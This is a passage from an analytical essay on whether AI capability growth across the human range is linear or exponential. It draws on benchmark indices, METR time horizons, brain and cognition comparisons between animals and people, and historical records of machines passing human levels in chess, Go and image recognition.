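The choice of questions distorts percentages further. If 60 of a benchmark's 100 questions are about equally hard, a small improvement at that level of difficulty will raise the score by 60 points. Lizka Vaintrob (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that people shouldn't interpret the slopes or turning points of benchmark graphs unless the scores have natural units, and that most scores don't.

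### How the Epoch Capabilities Index sets its intervals

Benchmarks also wear out. Once every new model scores nearly 100%, researchers need a harder test, and it's difficult to compare models that took different ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that model m's score on benchmark b is

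score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

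The link function σ determines how percentages convert into distances. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a score of 27% puts a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and 88% puts it two units above. The step from 50% to 88% is therefore twice as large as the step from 27% to 50%. With a straight-line link, it would be only 1.65 times as large.

We can't tell from the data which is right. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and Lewis notes that the two versions fitted about equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation. He doesn't think this choice matters much for the overall picture, since a model's ECI score correlates at about 0.97 with its simple rank. He is more worried by the assumption that every benchmark has a link of the same shape, without which the scale is only ordinal.

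Even if we accept the link, the ECI is only an interval scale, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero, and they put it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about language. On that scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, but this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 1.7 times as capable, because moving the zero down by ten units would change the ratio to 1.09.

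The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, in a roughly straight line. To see how little this shows about the shape of progress, define c = e^C and d = e^D. The formula then becomes

odds of a correct answer = (c/d)^α

which makes exactly the same predictions. Capability in the form c grows exponentially, by 73% a year. Nor is there anything special about 73%, because the size of the unit is also arbitrary. Halving all the capabilities and difficulties while doubling all the slopes leaves every prediction the same, but c then grows by only 32% a year. In chess a doubling of strength has a fixed meaning, a doubling of the odds. The ECI has no equivalent, because the same gain in capability changes the odds by different amounts on different benchmarks.

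### Time horizons and the same picture on another axis

Progress looks very different on METR's graph of time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI model. It then fits an S-curve to the model's chance of success against the logarithm of the time people took. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%.

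For a task that takes people time t and a model with horizon h, the curve is

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

With natural logarithms and a slope β of 1, the odds of success are h/t. A model with a one-hour horizon has even odds on a one-hour task, 2 to 1 on a half-hour task and 1 to 2 on a two-hour task. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the task as the opponent.

All three measures therefore have a form that adds and a form that multiplies.

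| Measure | Form in which steady progress is a straight line | Form in which it is an exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | Winning odds |
| ECI | Capability, C | e^C |
| METR's tasks | Logarithm of the time horizon | Time horizon |

Epoch's graph uses the middle column, and METR's time horizon belongs in the last one. Lewis argues that the two graphs, one fairly straight and the other exponential, show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes. As evidence, he plotted models' time horizons against the percentage of METR's tasks they completed. Each doubling of the horizon corresponded to about six more percentage points, so the logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with that percentage.

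We should expect this if the tasks are spread fairly evenly over the doublings of length, with about as many between one and two minutes as between one and two hours. A model then gains about the same number of tasks with each doubling of its horizon. Ho and colleagues found a similar relationship with the ECI, which predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² = 0.85).

Lewis's best-known test case is the upgrade from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 293 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.6, which had one of 719 minutes. If ability is proportional to the horizon, this upgrade added more ability than all previous AI progress combined (426 minutes against 293), which seems absurd to him. On a logarithmic scale, the upgrade is about 1.3 doublings, compared with roughly 14 from a one-second horizon to Opus 4.5.

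He admits that the example is partly unfair. Opus 4.6 was above the trend, its horizon was very uncertain, and measured by the 80% success horizon, the upgrade was only 40% as large as all earlier progress combined. But any exponential produces comparisons like this, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined. By the same measure, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

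The example shows that "ability" in ordinary speech isn't proportional to the time horizon, but it doesn't show that ability is proportional to the horizon's logarithm. If the world's stock of computing power doubles every year, each year also adds as much as all earlier history, yet we don't conclude that we should have measured its logarithm. Lewis allows that our impressions may compress reality, much as our eyes and ears compress brightness and loudness.

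His better argument is that the time a person needs for a task may grow exponentially with how far the task's difficulty exceeds the person's ability. A maths student might take an hour to answer an exam question that would take someone else weeks of study, but few people would say the student was hundreds of times as able. Studies of how long people take to answer test questions fit this reasonably well, since the times usually follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve). If he's right, an exponential rise in the time horizon partly reflects how people slow down on hard tasks, and the AI's underlying ability could be rising linearly.

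The ECI and the time horizon both seem to speed up in 2024, but their shared structure makes this agreement weaker evidence of a real acceleration. Lewis thinks a change in the tests could explain both speedups. METR's shortest tasks are single software actions, while its longer ones need many actions in sequence. If a task takes 20 steps, raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises the chance of completing the task from 12% to 36%. Constant progress could therefore look faster once models reach the longer tasks. The ECI's newer benchmarks also separate models more sharply than its older ones. Lewis calls the evidence for his explanation far from conclusive, because a real acceleration could have produced the same pattern.

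Fitting one curve to both kinds of task can lower a model's time horizon when its results improve. Lewis reports that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its time horizon by about 25%. The curve fitted to the edited data is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

### Time and money as natural units

One reply is that time needs no defence as a unit, because it has a true zero and a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task, whatever anyone thinks about intelligence. Vaintrob exempts time horizons from her complaint for this reason, along with the profits that AI agents earn and studies of how much faster people work with AI. Employers also pay for labour by the hour, so an AI that can do tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much.

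I think this is right about time and only partly right about ability. METR's graph shows exponential growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and this is true on any scale. But the graph can mislead when people use it to measure something else. As that length rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers found effects on their speed that ranged from 20% slower to 20% faster, with many caveats. Task length is evidently a poor guide to how much AI speeds people up.

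The hours also depend on who is being timed. If METR had recruited people who worked twice as fast, every task and every horizon would be half as long. The doubling time would stay the same, because every horizon would shrink by the same factor. The choice of people would matter more if those timed on the long tasks worked faster than those timed on the short ones.

Lewis considers money the least bad measure, because people care about it directly. Nobody needs a theory of intelligence to understand a doubling of unemployment. But the amount customers will pay for a better model reflects the improvement's value to them, which may be very different from its size. For example, a slightly better chess player can win nearly all the prize money. Money also lags behind capability, since businesses need time to make use of what a model can already do.

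### Whether minds have a single order at all

All of these measures assume that we can at least rank systems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single scale for intelligence, which they define as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are vastly many possible goals and environments, and there is no natural way to list them or to decide how much each should count.

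Suppose system A scores 9 on one task and 1 on another, while system B scores 4 on both. If the tasks count equally, A leads with an average of 5 to B's 4. If the second task counts three times as much as the first, A's average falls to 3 and B leads. Because the order depends on the choice of weights, the averages can't establish which system is ahead, let alone whether growth is linear or exponential.

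*Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a forum post with a similar complaint, describes asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and getting 401, although the model could program and write in dozens of languages. One reply reported that OpenAI's o3, released the day after a similar list of failures appeared, produced the requested 269 words. Another commenter accepted that AI abilities are uneven but expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, in which case a single line would describe the change well enough.

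There is also evidence that a single number can summarise much of a language model's performance. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues' single capability score explained 81% of the variation on average. It did less well where companies seemed to have specialised. Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that used images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. The *ADELE technical blog* objects that researchers can't consistently believe both that language models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their abilities are jagged. It proposes defining a moderate number of abilities in advance and measuring each one.

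A single score that works for comparing language models may not work for anything else. Language models have similar designs and learn from similar data, so it isn't surprising that they tend to get better at the same things. Their similarity is no reason to expect the same score to work for comparing a language model with a person, let alone a mouse.

The objection is weaker when one system is at least as good as another at everything. Every set of weights then gives the same order, so we can say a model has improved on its predecessor without deciding how much each skill counts. But the weights still determine the size of the improvement, and therefore the shape of the trend. A mouse and a language model don't even have a clear order, since the model can write an essay and the mouse can find its way through a hedge.

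## How wide the human range is compared with the range of animals

Even if no single scale covers all minds, we can compare people and animals on specific measures, such as brain weight or memory test scores. We can use these to check the argument's second premise, that the human range is narrow.

Which of two ranges is wider often depends on whether we subtract or divide. Alexander points out in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* that two kinds of blue whale differ more in size than a bacterium and an elephant do. This is true if we subtract one weight from the other. But an elephant weighs over a billion billion times as much as a bacterium, while the larger whale probably weighs at most about twice as much as the smaller one. For the argument about straight lines, we need to divide, because how much an exponential curve bends across a range depends on the ratio of the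 range's highest value to its lowest.

The range can also be wide or narrow in three different senses:

- Performance: how much better the best people are at a task than the weakest.
- Hardware: how much people's brains differ physically.
- Engineering effort: how much work it takes to improve a machine from the level of the weakest person to that of the best.

Yudkowsky's case for a narrow range is mostly about hardware, Grace's reply is about engineering effort, and benchmark scores measure performance.

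### Brains and evolutionary time

Brain weight is the simplest hardware measure. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024), a review of brain anatomy, gives weights from 900 to 1,720 grams among 1,130 human adults. The brains of 42 captive chimpanzees weighed from 308 to 458 grams, with an average of about 390.

The lightest human brain is 510 grams heavier than the average chimp's, and the heaviest human brain is 820 grams heavier than the lightest. In grams, the human range is therefore wider than the gap between the average chimp and the lightest human brain. As a ratio it is narrower, because the lightest human brain weighs 2.3 times as much as the average chimp's and the heaviest weighs 1.9 times as much as the lightest.

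Alexander made a similar comparison with brain volumes, which ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men and from 275 to 500 in chimps. He suggested, as a very weak estimate, that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot might equal the gap between the village idiot and a chimp. But he was comparing differences in volume, and the human range looks narrower in ratios. The largest human brain in his sample was 1.4 times the size of the smallest, which was more than twice the size of the largest chimp brain.

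The *encephalization quotient* (EQ) corrects for body size, since large animals tend to have large brains whatever their intelligence. It divides an animal's brain weight by the typical brain weight of a mammal of its size. In a common version, that typical weight in grams is

0.12 · (body weight in grams)^(2/3)

Pittella gives averages of a 1,400-gram brain in a 70-kilogram person and a 390-gram brain in a 54-kilogram chimp. These give EQs of about 6.9 and 2.3, close to the 7.5 and 2.5 that Alexander uses. At a fixed body size, EQ rises in proportion to brain weight. So if the average person has an EQ of 7.5, a person of the same size would have an EQ of about 4.8 with the lightest human brain and about 9.2 with the heaviest.

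Another measure is the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles much of perception, language and planning. Pittella lists three sizeable studies of people, which found ranges of 10 to 25 billion, 14.7 to 32 billion and 7.2 to 14.4 billion. In each study, the highest count was at least twice the lowest. The only chimp count in the review, from one female, is 7.4 billion, slightly more than the lowest human count.

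The table shows the gap between animals and people on each measure, both as a difference and as a ratio. For brain weight, the small animal is the mouse lemur, a tiny primate. *The lemur baseline* (Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler, 2020) gives its brain volume as 1.6 cubic centimetres, which weighs roughly 1.6 grams. The other two rows start from the mouse, whose cortex has about 14 million neurons. The human neuron counts come from the first of the three studies.

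| Measure | Small animal to chimp | Chimp to lowest human | Lowest to highest human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain weight (grams) | +390, ×240 | +510, ×2.3 | +820, ×1.9 |
| Cortical neurons (billions) | +7.4, ×530 | +2.6, ×1.4 | +15, ×2.5 |
| EQ | +2, ×5 | +2.3, ×1.9 | +4.4, ×1.9 |

In every row, the human range is the longest step if we measure steps by subtraction, but the step from the small animal to the chimp is the longest if we measure them by division. For brain weight, the human range covers 48% of the distance from the mouse lemur to the heaviest human brain if we subtract, but only 9% if we use logarithms.

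So the second premise holds fairly well for hardware. If brain weight grew exponentially, it would stay within about 8% of a straight line as it crossed the human range. Brain weight also varied within other species, by a factor of 1.5 among Pittella's chimps and 1.3 among the 19 young male mice in *When larger brains do not have more neurons*. Those samples are much smaller than the human one, so they probably missed more of the extremes.

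None of these measures is a good guide to intelligence. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* reports a correlation of around 0.3 between brain size and intelligence within humans, so size accounts for only about 9% of the variation. The people with the lightest and heaviest brains are therefore unlikely to be the least and most intelligent. Part of the spread in brain weight reflects height and sex. EQ has a further problem for individuals, because gaining weight lowers a person's EQ even if their brain stays the same size.

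The neuron counts are also uncertain. The three studies' averages range from 10.2 to 21 billion, and the people in them surely didn't differ that much, so the counting methods must explain a lot of the disagreement. Whole-brain counts are based on even less data. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, found data on only nine human brains, with about 62 to 95 billion neurons each. Of the five whose weights he also had, the lightest brain had nearly the most neurons.

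How species rank by neuron count depends on which neurons are counted. An elephant has about 251 billion neurons, nearly three times as many as a person, but *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* reports that only 5.6 billion of them are in the cortex. That is fewer cortical neurons than a chimp has.

Evolutionary time gives the clearest support for a narrow human range. The ancestors of lemurs split from ours about 60 million years ago, and the ancestors of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago. Nine tenths of the time since the lemur split had passed before our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. People alive today share much more recent ancestors, so they have had very little of this time to diverge, whether we compare times by subtracting or by dividing.

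But equal stretches of evolutionary time can produce different amounts of change. Chimps have been evolving for as long as we have since the split from lemurs, but their brains grew much less. In our own line, the space inside the skull grew from about 413 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus afarensis*, an early relative, to 1,350 in modern humans. So evolution could have made a large change in ability during a short part of the timeline, as Alexander suspected.

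### Animals and people on the same tasks

Tests of behaviour get closer to what we want to know. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) made the broadest comparison, using 16 tasks to compare 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward and judging which of two quantities was larger. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and copying a solution an experimenter had demonstrated.

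Children and chimps both got about 68% of the physical trials right, and orangutans got 59%. On the social trials, the children got 74% right, about twice the score of either ape. Fichtel and colleagues later gave the same tests to three species of lemur.

| Task (percentage correct) | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans | Mouse lemurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging which quantity is larger | 71 | 66 | 64 | 66 |
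| Remembering where a reward is | 91 | 95 | 85 | 67 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 | 0 |
| Working out what someone intended | 85 | 59 | 56 | 71 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 | 0 |

Yudkowsky's line would be hard to draw from these results. Mouse lemurs judged quantities as well as chimps did, with brains less than 1/200 the size, and chimps were three times as successful as the children at using the stick. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* and found that the monkeys did about as well as apes overall.

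Herrmann and colleagues also compared the spread of scores within each species, adjusting for its average score, and found no significant differences between species. This suggests that humans aren't unusually varied, at least at the age of two and a half. It doesn't tell us much about the full human range, though, because the battery makes differences in ability look smaller than they are. Most adults would presumably get nearly everything right, so it couldn't separate an average adult from a brilliant one. Guessing also raises the lowest scores, since a subject choosing at random between two cups will be right half the time.

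Estimating numbers is a task with a more useful scale. In *Basic Math in Monkeys and College Students*, Cantlon and Brannon (2007) showed two monkeys and 14 students one set of dots and then another. The subjects then had to touch whichever of two further sets had as many dots as the first two combined. The students were right 94% of the time and the monkeys 76%, and they responded at similar speeds.

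Cantlon and Brannon also estimated each group's *Weber fraction*, which measures how imprecise the sense of number is. With a Weber fraction of 0.2, someone's impression of 10 dots typically varies by about 2, and of 100 dots by about 20. The students' Weber fraction was 0.22 and the monkeys' was 0.45, so the students' sense of number was about twice as precise.

People differ from each other by about the same factor as the monkeys and the students. In *On the functional independence of numerical acuity and visual working memory*, the average Weber fraction was 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Two people one standard deviation below and above the average, at 0.13 and 0.27, differ by a factor of 2.1.

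Subtraction gives a less stable answer, because which gap is larger depends on how we express sharpness. The two people's Weber fractions differ by 0.14, which is less than the 0.23 between the monkeys and the students. But if we measure sharpness as 1 divided by the Weber fraction, the two people score 7.7 and 3.7, a difference of 4.0, while the students and monkeys score 4.5 and 2.2, a difference of only 2.3. The ratios are the same size under both measures.

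People's Weber fractions in one half of the test correlated at only 0.67 with those in the other half, so part of the human spread is measurement error. The methods also differed between the two studies. *Comparing Numerical Comparison Tasks* (Guillaume and Van Rinsveld, 2018) reviewed more than 68 experiments and found that average Weber fractions for young adults ranged from under 0.10 to over 0.60, a much larger gap than Cantlon and Brannon found between monkeys and students. A comparison within one study is therefore much more informative than one across studies.

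Memory tests suggest a much wider gap between species. Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023), in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, showed two bonobos a coloured square, removed it, then asked them to pick the same colour from two squares. With no delay, one was right 85% of the time and the other 88%. After two seconds this fell to just over 70%, and after ten seconds they were guessing. People can do this kind of task without errors after 48 hours.

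That is more than 30,000 times as long as the five seconds at which the bonobos still did slightly better than chance. But a person only has to remember the word "blue", so having a word for the colour may explain most of the difference.

Lind and colleagues also tested whether bonobos could learn the order of two colours. For example, one button was correct after blue then yellow, and the other after any other pair. Four bonobos were still near chance after an average of 2,370 trials, while five students learned the task in 20 to 28 trials. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) collected 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals and found that animals regularly confuse short sequences, sometimes after thousands of trials.

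Taken at face value, the results show at least a hundredfold gap between bonobos and students, and only a 1.4-fold difference among the students. But the task was too easy to show how much the students differed. To pass, a student had to get 80% of the last 20 trials right, so nobody could finish in fewer than 20.

*Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* (Reindl, Seed and colleagues, 2025) argued that such tests exaggerate the gap between species, because the right answer is arbitrary and animals don't know to watch the order. In the paper's version, an experimenter dropped two things into a tube. For half the adults and children, the order mattered for a visible reason, since a paper towel that went in first blocked the tube and stopped the reward from falling out of reach. For the rest, the order mattered just as much but for no visible reason.

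With a visible reason, adults got 81% right and children 78%. Without one, adults got 69% and children 52%, and children didn't match those given a reason until age 11. No chimpanzee passed within the planned 300 trials, but one passed after 324. Even with a visible reason, individual adults' scores ranged from 33% to 100%.

Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) replied in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis* that the monkeys never got past training and only one chimp learned the task, so the results confirmed a divide between humans and animals. They seem right that a gap exists. But the drop in people's scores shows that how a task is set up matters a lot, so the hundredfold figure is poor evidence of the gap's size. Individual adults on this harder task were also much less alike than the five students.

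Reversal learning tasks measure flexibility by having an animal or person learn which of two choices brings a reward, then learn the opposite when the experimenter switches the reward. *Reversal Learning in Humans and Gerbils* reports that both species adapted faster to the second switch than to the first. Of the 21 people, three failed to learn the initial rule and another two failed the first reversal.

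In *Serial visual reversal learning in captive black-handed spider monkeys, Ateles geoffroyi*, all 12 monkeys managed the first reversal, but the slowest needed 43 sessions, about four times as many as the fastest, which needed 11. Wide variation within a species therefore isn't unique to humans. Some people fail tasks simple enough to give to gerbils, but the monkeys' task was different, so this doesn't mean that spider monkeys are more reliable learners than people.

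A commenter in an online discussion of the human range quotes a 1960s experiment in which subjects had to learn to pick the odd one out from a set of objects. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best human group 138. The difference in trials between the children and the best humans was slightly smaller than that between the children and the monkeys, but the ratio was much larger. The best humans learned 5.5 times as fast as the children, who learned 1.9 times as fast as the monkeys. Young children aren't the weakest adults, so the gap between them and the best humans reflects age as well as differences in ability.

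### Tasks that animals cannot attempt

All of these tests leave out what people usually mean by human intelligence. No animal can read a question, write a program, prove a theorem or play chess. Every animal scores zero on these tasks, so only the human part of the cross-species scale is useful for them.

Many people also score zero. AI Impacts notes that in one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. If we take the scores literally, there is no gap between a mouse and the weakest entrant, and the human range takes up the whole scale. We can't calculate the ratio of the human range to that gap, because that would mean dividing by zero.

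A student who scores zero on the Putnam still knows far more mathematics than a mouse. The problems are too hard to measure that knowledge, just as the tasks in the primate battery are too easy to separate adults. People tend to score close together near the top of tests that animals can take, while tests designed to find the best people spread them out. A writer can therefore usually choose a test that makes the human range look narrow or wide.

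### How far apart people are

There is still a good case that people are much alike. Yudkowsky's anatomical argument supports this, and the limited evidence available suggests that brain size and neuron count vary among people by a factor of roughly two. The same online discussion cites the psychologist David Wechsler, who in 1935 compared people near the top and bottom of groups of a thousand. On abilities with a natural unit, such as running speed and memory span, those near the top were often only two or three times as good as those near the bottom.

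The argument for a wide human range is that some people produce much more than others. AI Impacts cites the physicist William Shockley, who found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. Some people make a similar claim about programmers, though others dispute it. These comparisons leave out people who were never hired for these jobs, so the gap across the whole population should be wider.

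The two cases can be reconciled because small advantages multiply. Suppose that publishing a good paper takes five skills, such as choosing a problem, finding a method and writing up the results, and that output is proportional to the product of all five. If one researcher is 1.6 times as good as another at each skill, she will produce 1.6^5, or about 10, times as much. Research output can therefore vary widely between people even if each skill varies little.

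This is a problem for the argument about straight lines, because an exponential looks nearly straight over a twofold range but clearly curved over a tenfold range. People who follow AI progress mostly care about research, programming and other work that combines many skills. For such work the second premise looks doubtful, even if it is true of each skill and of the brain.

Some of the gap between people also comes from practice. The world chess champion was once a beginner with much the same brain, so natural ability can't explain the whole gap between a champion and a beginner. One commenter under Alexander's essay made a similar point about newborn babies, who can't tell shapes apart. An ordinary adult is far better at a visual puzzle, but not because the adult has a better brain.

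History makes the effect of training even clearer. A thousand years ago most people couldn't read or do written arithmetic, and now most can, though human brains have hardly changed. To measure differences in natural ability, we would have to give people the same training and then compare them. Chess ratings and comparisons of scientists don't control for training in this way. AI Impacts concedes that it isn't clear how much of the spread in performance comes from general ability and how much from learning or other skills.

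This objection makes chess ratings weak evidence that people's natural abilities are far apart. But it doesn't affect how long AI takes to get from beginner to champion level, because AI has to cover the whole distance, including the part that people cover by practising.

### Why human variation says little about engineering effort

Grace used the example of rocket cars to show that brains can be similar even if it would take a lot of engineering work to get from a weak mind to a strong one, because the weak mind could be a broken copy of a good design. It is much easier to make a machine worse by breaking a random part than to improve it by adding one.

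Genetics gives a reason to expect many slightly broken copies. Some of the new mutations in each generation harm the brain. Natural selection removes harmful mutations because people who carry them have slightly fewer children, but new ones keep arriving. The number of harmful mutations that remain in a population is its *mutational load*.

To see where the mutation load settles in a simplified case, suppose each person gets one new harmful mutation, and each mutation they carry reduces their expected number of children by 1%.

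1. If people carry n such mutations on average, selection removes about 0.01n per person in each generation.
2. The number stops changing when selection removes as many as arrive, so 0.01n = 1 and n = 100.
3. People don't all carry exactly 100. If the mutations are independent, the standard deviation is about √100, or 10, so roughly 95% of people carry between 80 and 120.
4. If each mutation also lowers some ability by 1%, a person with 80 of them is about 1.5 times as able as a person with 120.

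The width of the human range depends on how often mutations arise, how strongly selection acts against them and how much harm each one does, not on how hard it is to design a better brain.

So we can't infer from human variation whether AI will cross the human range quickly or slowly. Grace allows that human variation would be informative if the harm from a single mutation were closely related to the difficulty of making a small improvement by design. There doesn't seem to be much reason to expect this. A one-letter change in a gene can cause a severe disability, and reversing that change in an affected person's genes would be far easier than inventing a human brain.

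Alexander notes that most mutations that harm the brain probably make it less efficient without making it smaller. If so, brain size understates how much people differ in intelligence, and two brains that look almost identical could perform very differently. Runners' bodies are also nearly the same in design, yet the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners, according to AI Impacts' figures.

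Other evidence about the brain could be a better guide to engineering effort. AI Impacts suggests that if people were quickly becoming more intelligent because of new features in the brain's design, such features might not be very hard to find. If people became much more intelligent when their brains used more energy, making an AI bigger might bring large gains. Neither inference would depend on how far apart the weakest and best people are today.

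## How long machines took to cross the human range in games and image recognition

For a few tasks, engineers have already raised machines from a beginner's level to a champion's, and we can look up how long it took. These records are useful because we can infer little about the work required from differences between people. AI Impacts has published case studies of six such tasks, mostly in October 2020.

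| Task | Years from first attempt to beginner | Years inside the human range | Known years of progress above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | about 49 (1957–2006) | 20, and still improving |
| Go | under 19 | over 30 (before 1987–2017) | over 3 |
| Draughts | about 4, at most 10 | about 38, at least 33 (to 1994) | 13, until perfect play |
| StarCraft | about 0 | about 21 (1998–2018) | over 2 |
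| ImageNet | over 14 | 3 (2012–2015) | over 5 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | first system was already near expert level | 10 or 20, for the last stretch only | unclear |

The chess figure in the last column runs to 2026, while the others stop in 2020 or earlier. In all four games, machines spent decades inside the human range and much less time below it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, machines took at least 14 years to match an untrained person and then only three more to pass a trained one.

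### How firm the dates are

For chess, AI Impacts measures from an Elo rating of 800 to the point when a program's rating passed the highest that any person has held, Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The end date is fairly firm, because the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated a program called Rybka at 2902 in 2006. Ending instead in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match, would give 40 years. The start date is less certain. It comes from Moravec's graph, and AI Impacts couldn't find where he got the early ratings. Another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950.

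The early record of Go is mostly guesswork, because programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no ratings. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) uses estimates by the Go programmer David Fotland and a Go wiki, which suggest that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. For the end of the crossing, she uses DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. A version revealed that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasons that if the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, the October version would win more than half. This follows if odds multiply along a chain of opponents, as the Elo formula assumes.

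AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* has no ratings and relies on match results instead. In 1956, Arthur Samuel showed on television a draughts program that, by a later account, easily beat novices. In 1994, the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer. Chinook took the title, but the games show only that it was about as good as the best human. AI Impacts found contradictions in its sources and calls the data somewhat unreliable.

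The dates for StarCraft, a video game of war and resource management, are the least precise of the four games. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dates beginner level to 1998, the year the game came out, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The paper dates superhuman level to 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional 5–0. That player seems to have finished 13th in that year's circuit, so "superhuman" here means a high professional level. AlphaStar was also playing the sequel, StarCraft II, so the two ends of the range come from different games.

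In the ImageNet test, a program offers five categories for a photograph and is right if one of them fits. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (AI Impacts, 2020) set the beginner level at an error rate of 19%, the median for five people who took the test for the paper and got between 11% and 26% wrong. It set the top of the range at 5.1%, the error rate of the better of two people who had studied the categories and practised on a few hundred images. A neural network called AlexNet passed the beginner level in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and a Microsoft network passed the top of the range in 2015 with 4.5%.

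There are no professional ImageNet labelers, so the top of this range is the performance of people with a little training. A chess range with the same upper limit would end far below the world champion. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project prompted by AI Impacts, treats the same 5.1% error rate as average human performance. It sets beginner level at roughly twice that rate and superhuman level at half of it. By those definitions, machines crossed the range in four years, from 2013 to 2017.

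Diabetic retinopathy is eye damage that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson averaged the results of 14 specialists, who caught 82% of diseased eyes and correctly cleared 95% of healthy ones. On the same measures, the first algorithm scored 88% and 84% in 1996, and a Google system scored 98% and 93% in late 2016. Johnson puts the time between the two systems at about ten years, although the dates are twenty years apart.

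Scores did not climb steadily in between. One system scored 86% and 77% in 2007 and another 97% and 59% in 2013, each on its own set of images. A good result on one set of images also does not guarantee a good result on another. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from US veterans, in which the algorithms caught between 51% and 86% of diseased eyes. Most of them did no better than human graders.

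In poker, the length of the crossing depends heavily on the chosen endpoint. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts 18 years in limit Texas hold 'em, from a better-than-average program in 1997 to Cepheus in 2015. But Cepheus was unbeatable, a much stricter standard than passing the best human. Polaris, a program developed in 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals, and using it as the endpoint would shorten the crossing to about ten years.

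These dates are accurate enough to show whether a crossing took decades or a few years, but not to make the difference between 38 and 49 years meaningful.

### Chess before and after the champion

Alan Turing wrote a chess algorithm before any computer could run it, and worked out each move by hand, which took 15 to 30 minutes. Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 could play a full game on an IBM mainframe. In 1967 MacHack became the first program to enter a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four. The chess master David Levy saw no point in playing a formal match against a computer until 1977. Thompson and colleagues attribute the progress that followed to faster searching, which reached 200 million positions a second with Deep Blue.

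Chess programs kept improving after they passed the human champion, so we can check whether their rate of improvement changed at that point. The table gives the average gain on three rating lists. The lists use different scales, so only the gains are comparable between them.

| Period | Ratings | Rise in Elo | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–2006 | Moravec, then the Swedish list | 800 to 2902 | 43 |
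| 2006–2019 | Swedish list | 2902 to 3529 | 47 |
| 2019–2023 | Swedish list | 3529 to 3610 | 24 |
| 2016–2020 | Stockfish 8 to 12 on one type of computer | 3309 to 3530 | 58 |
| 2020–2026 | Stockfish 12 to 18 on one type of computer | 3530 to 3665 | 25 |
| 2023–2026 | Stockfish 16 to 19, another tester | 3811 to 3905 | 30 |

The Swedish figure for 2019 comes from Sandin and Haworth. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) reports the first program above 3600. Stockfish is a free program that has long been among the strongest. Computer Chess Index (2026) tested Stockfish's versions on the same processor, and Pohl (2026) ran the most recent comparison.

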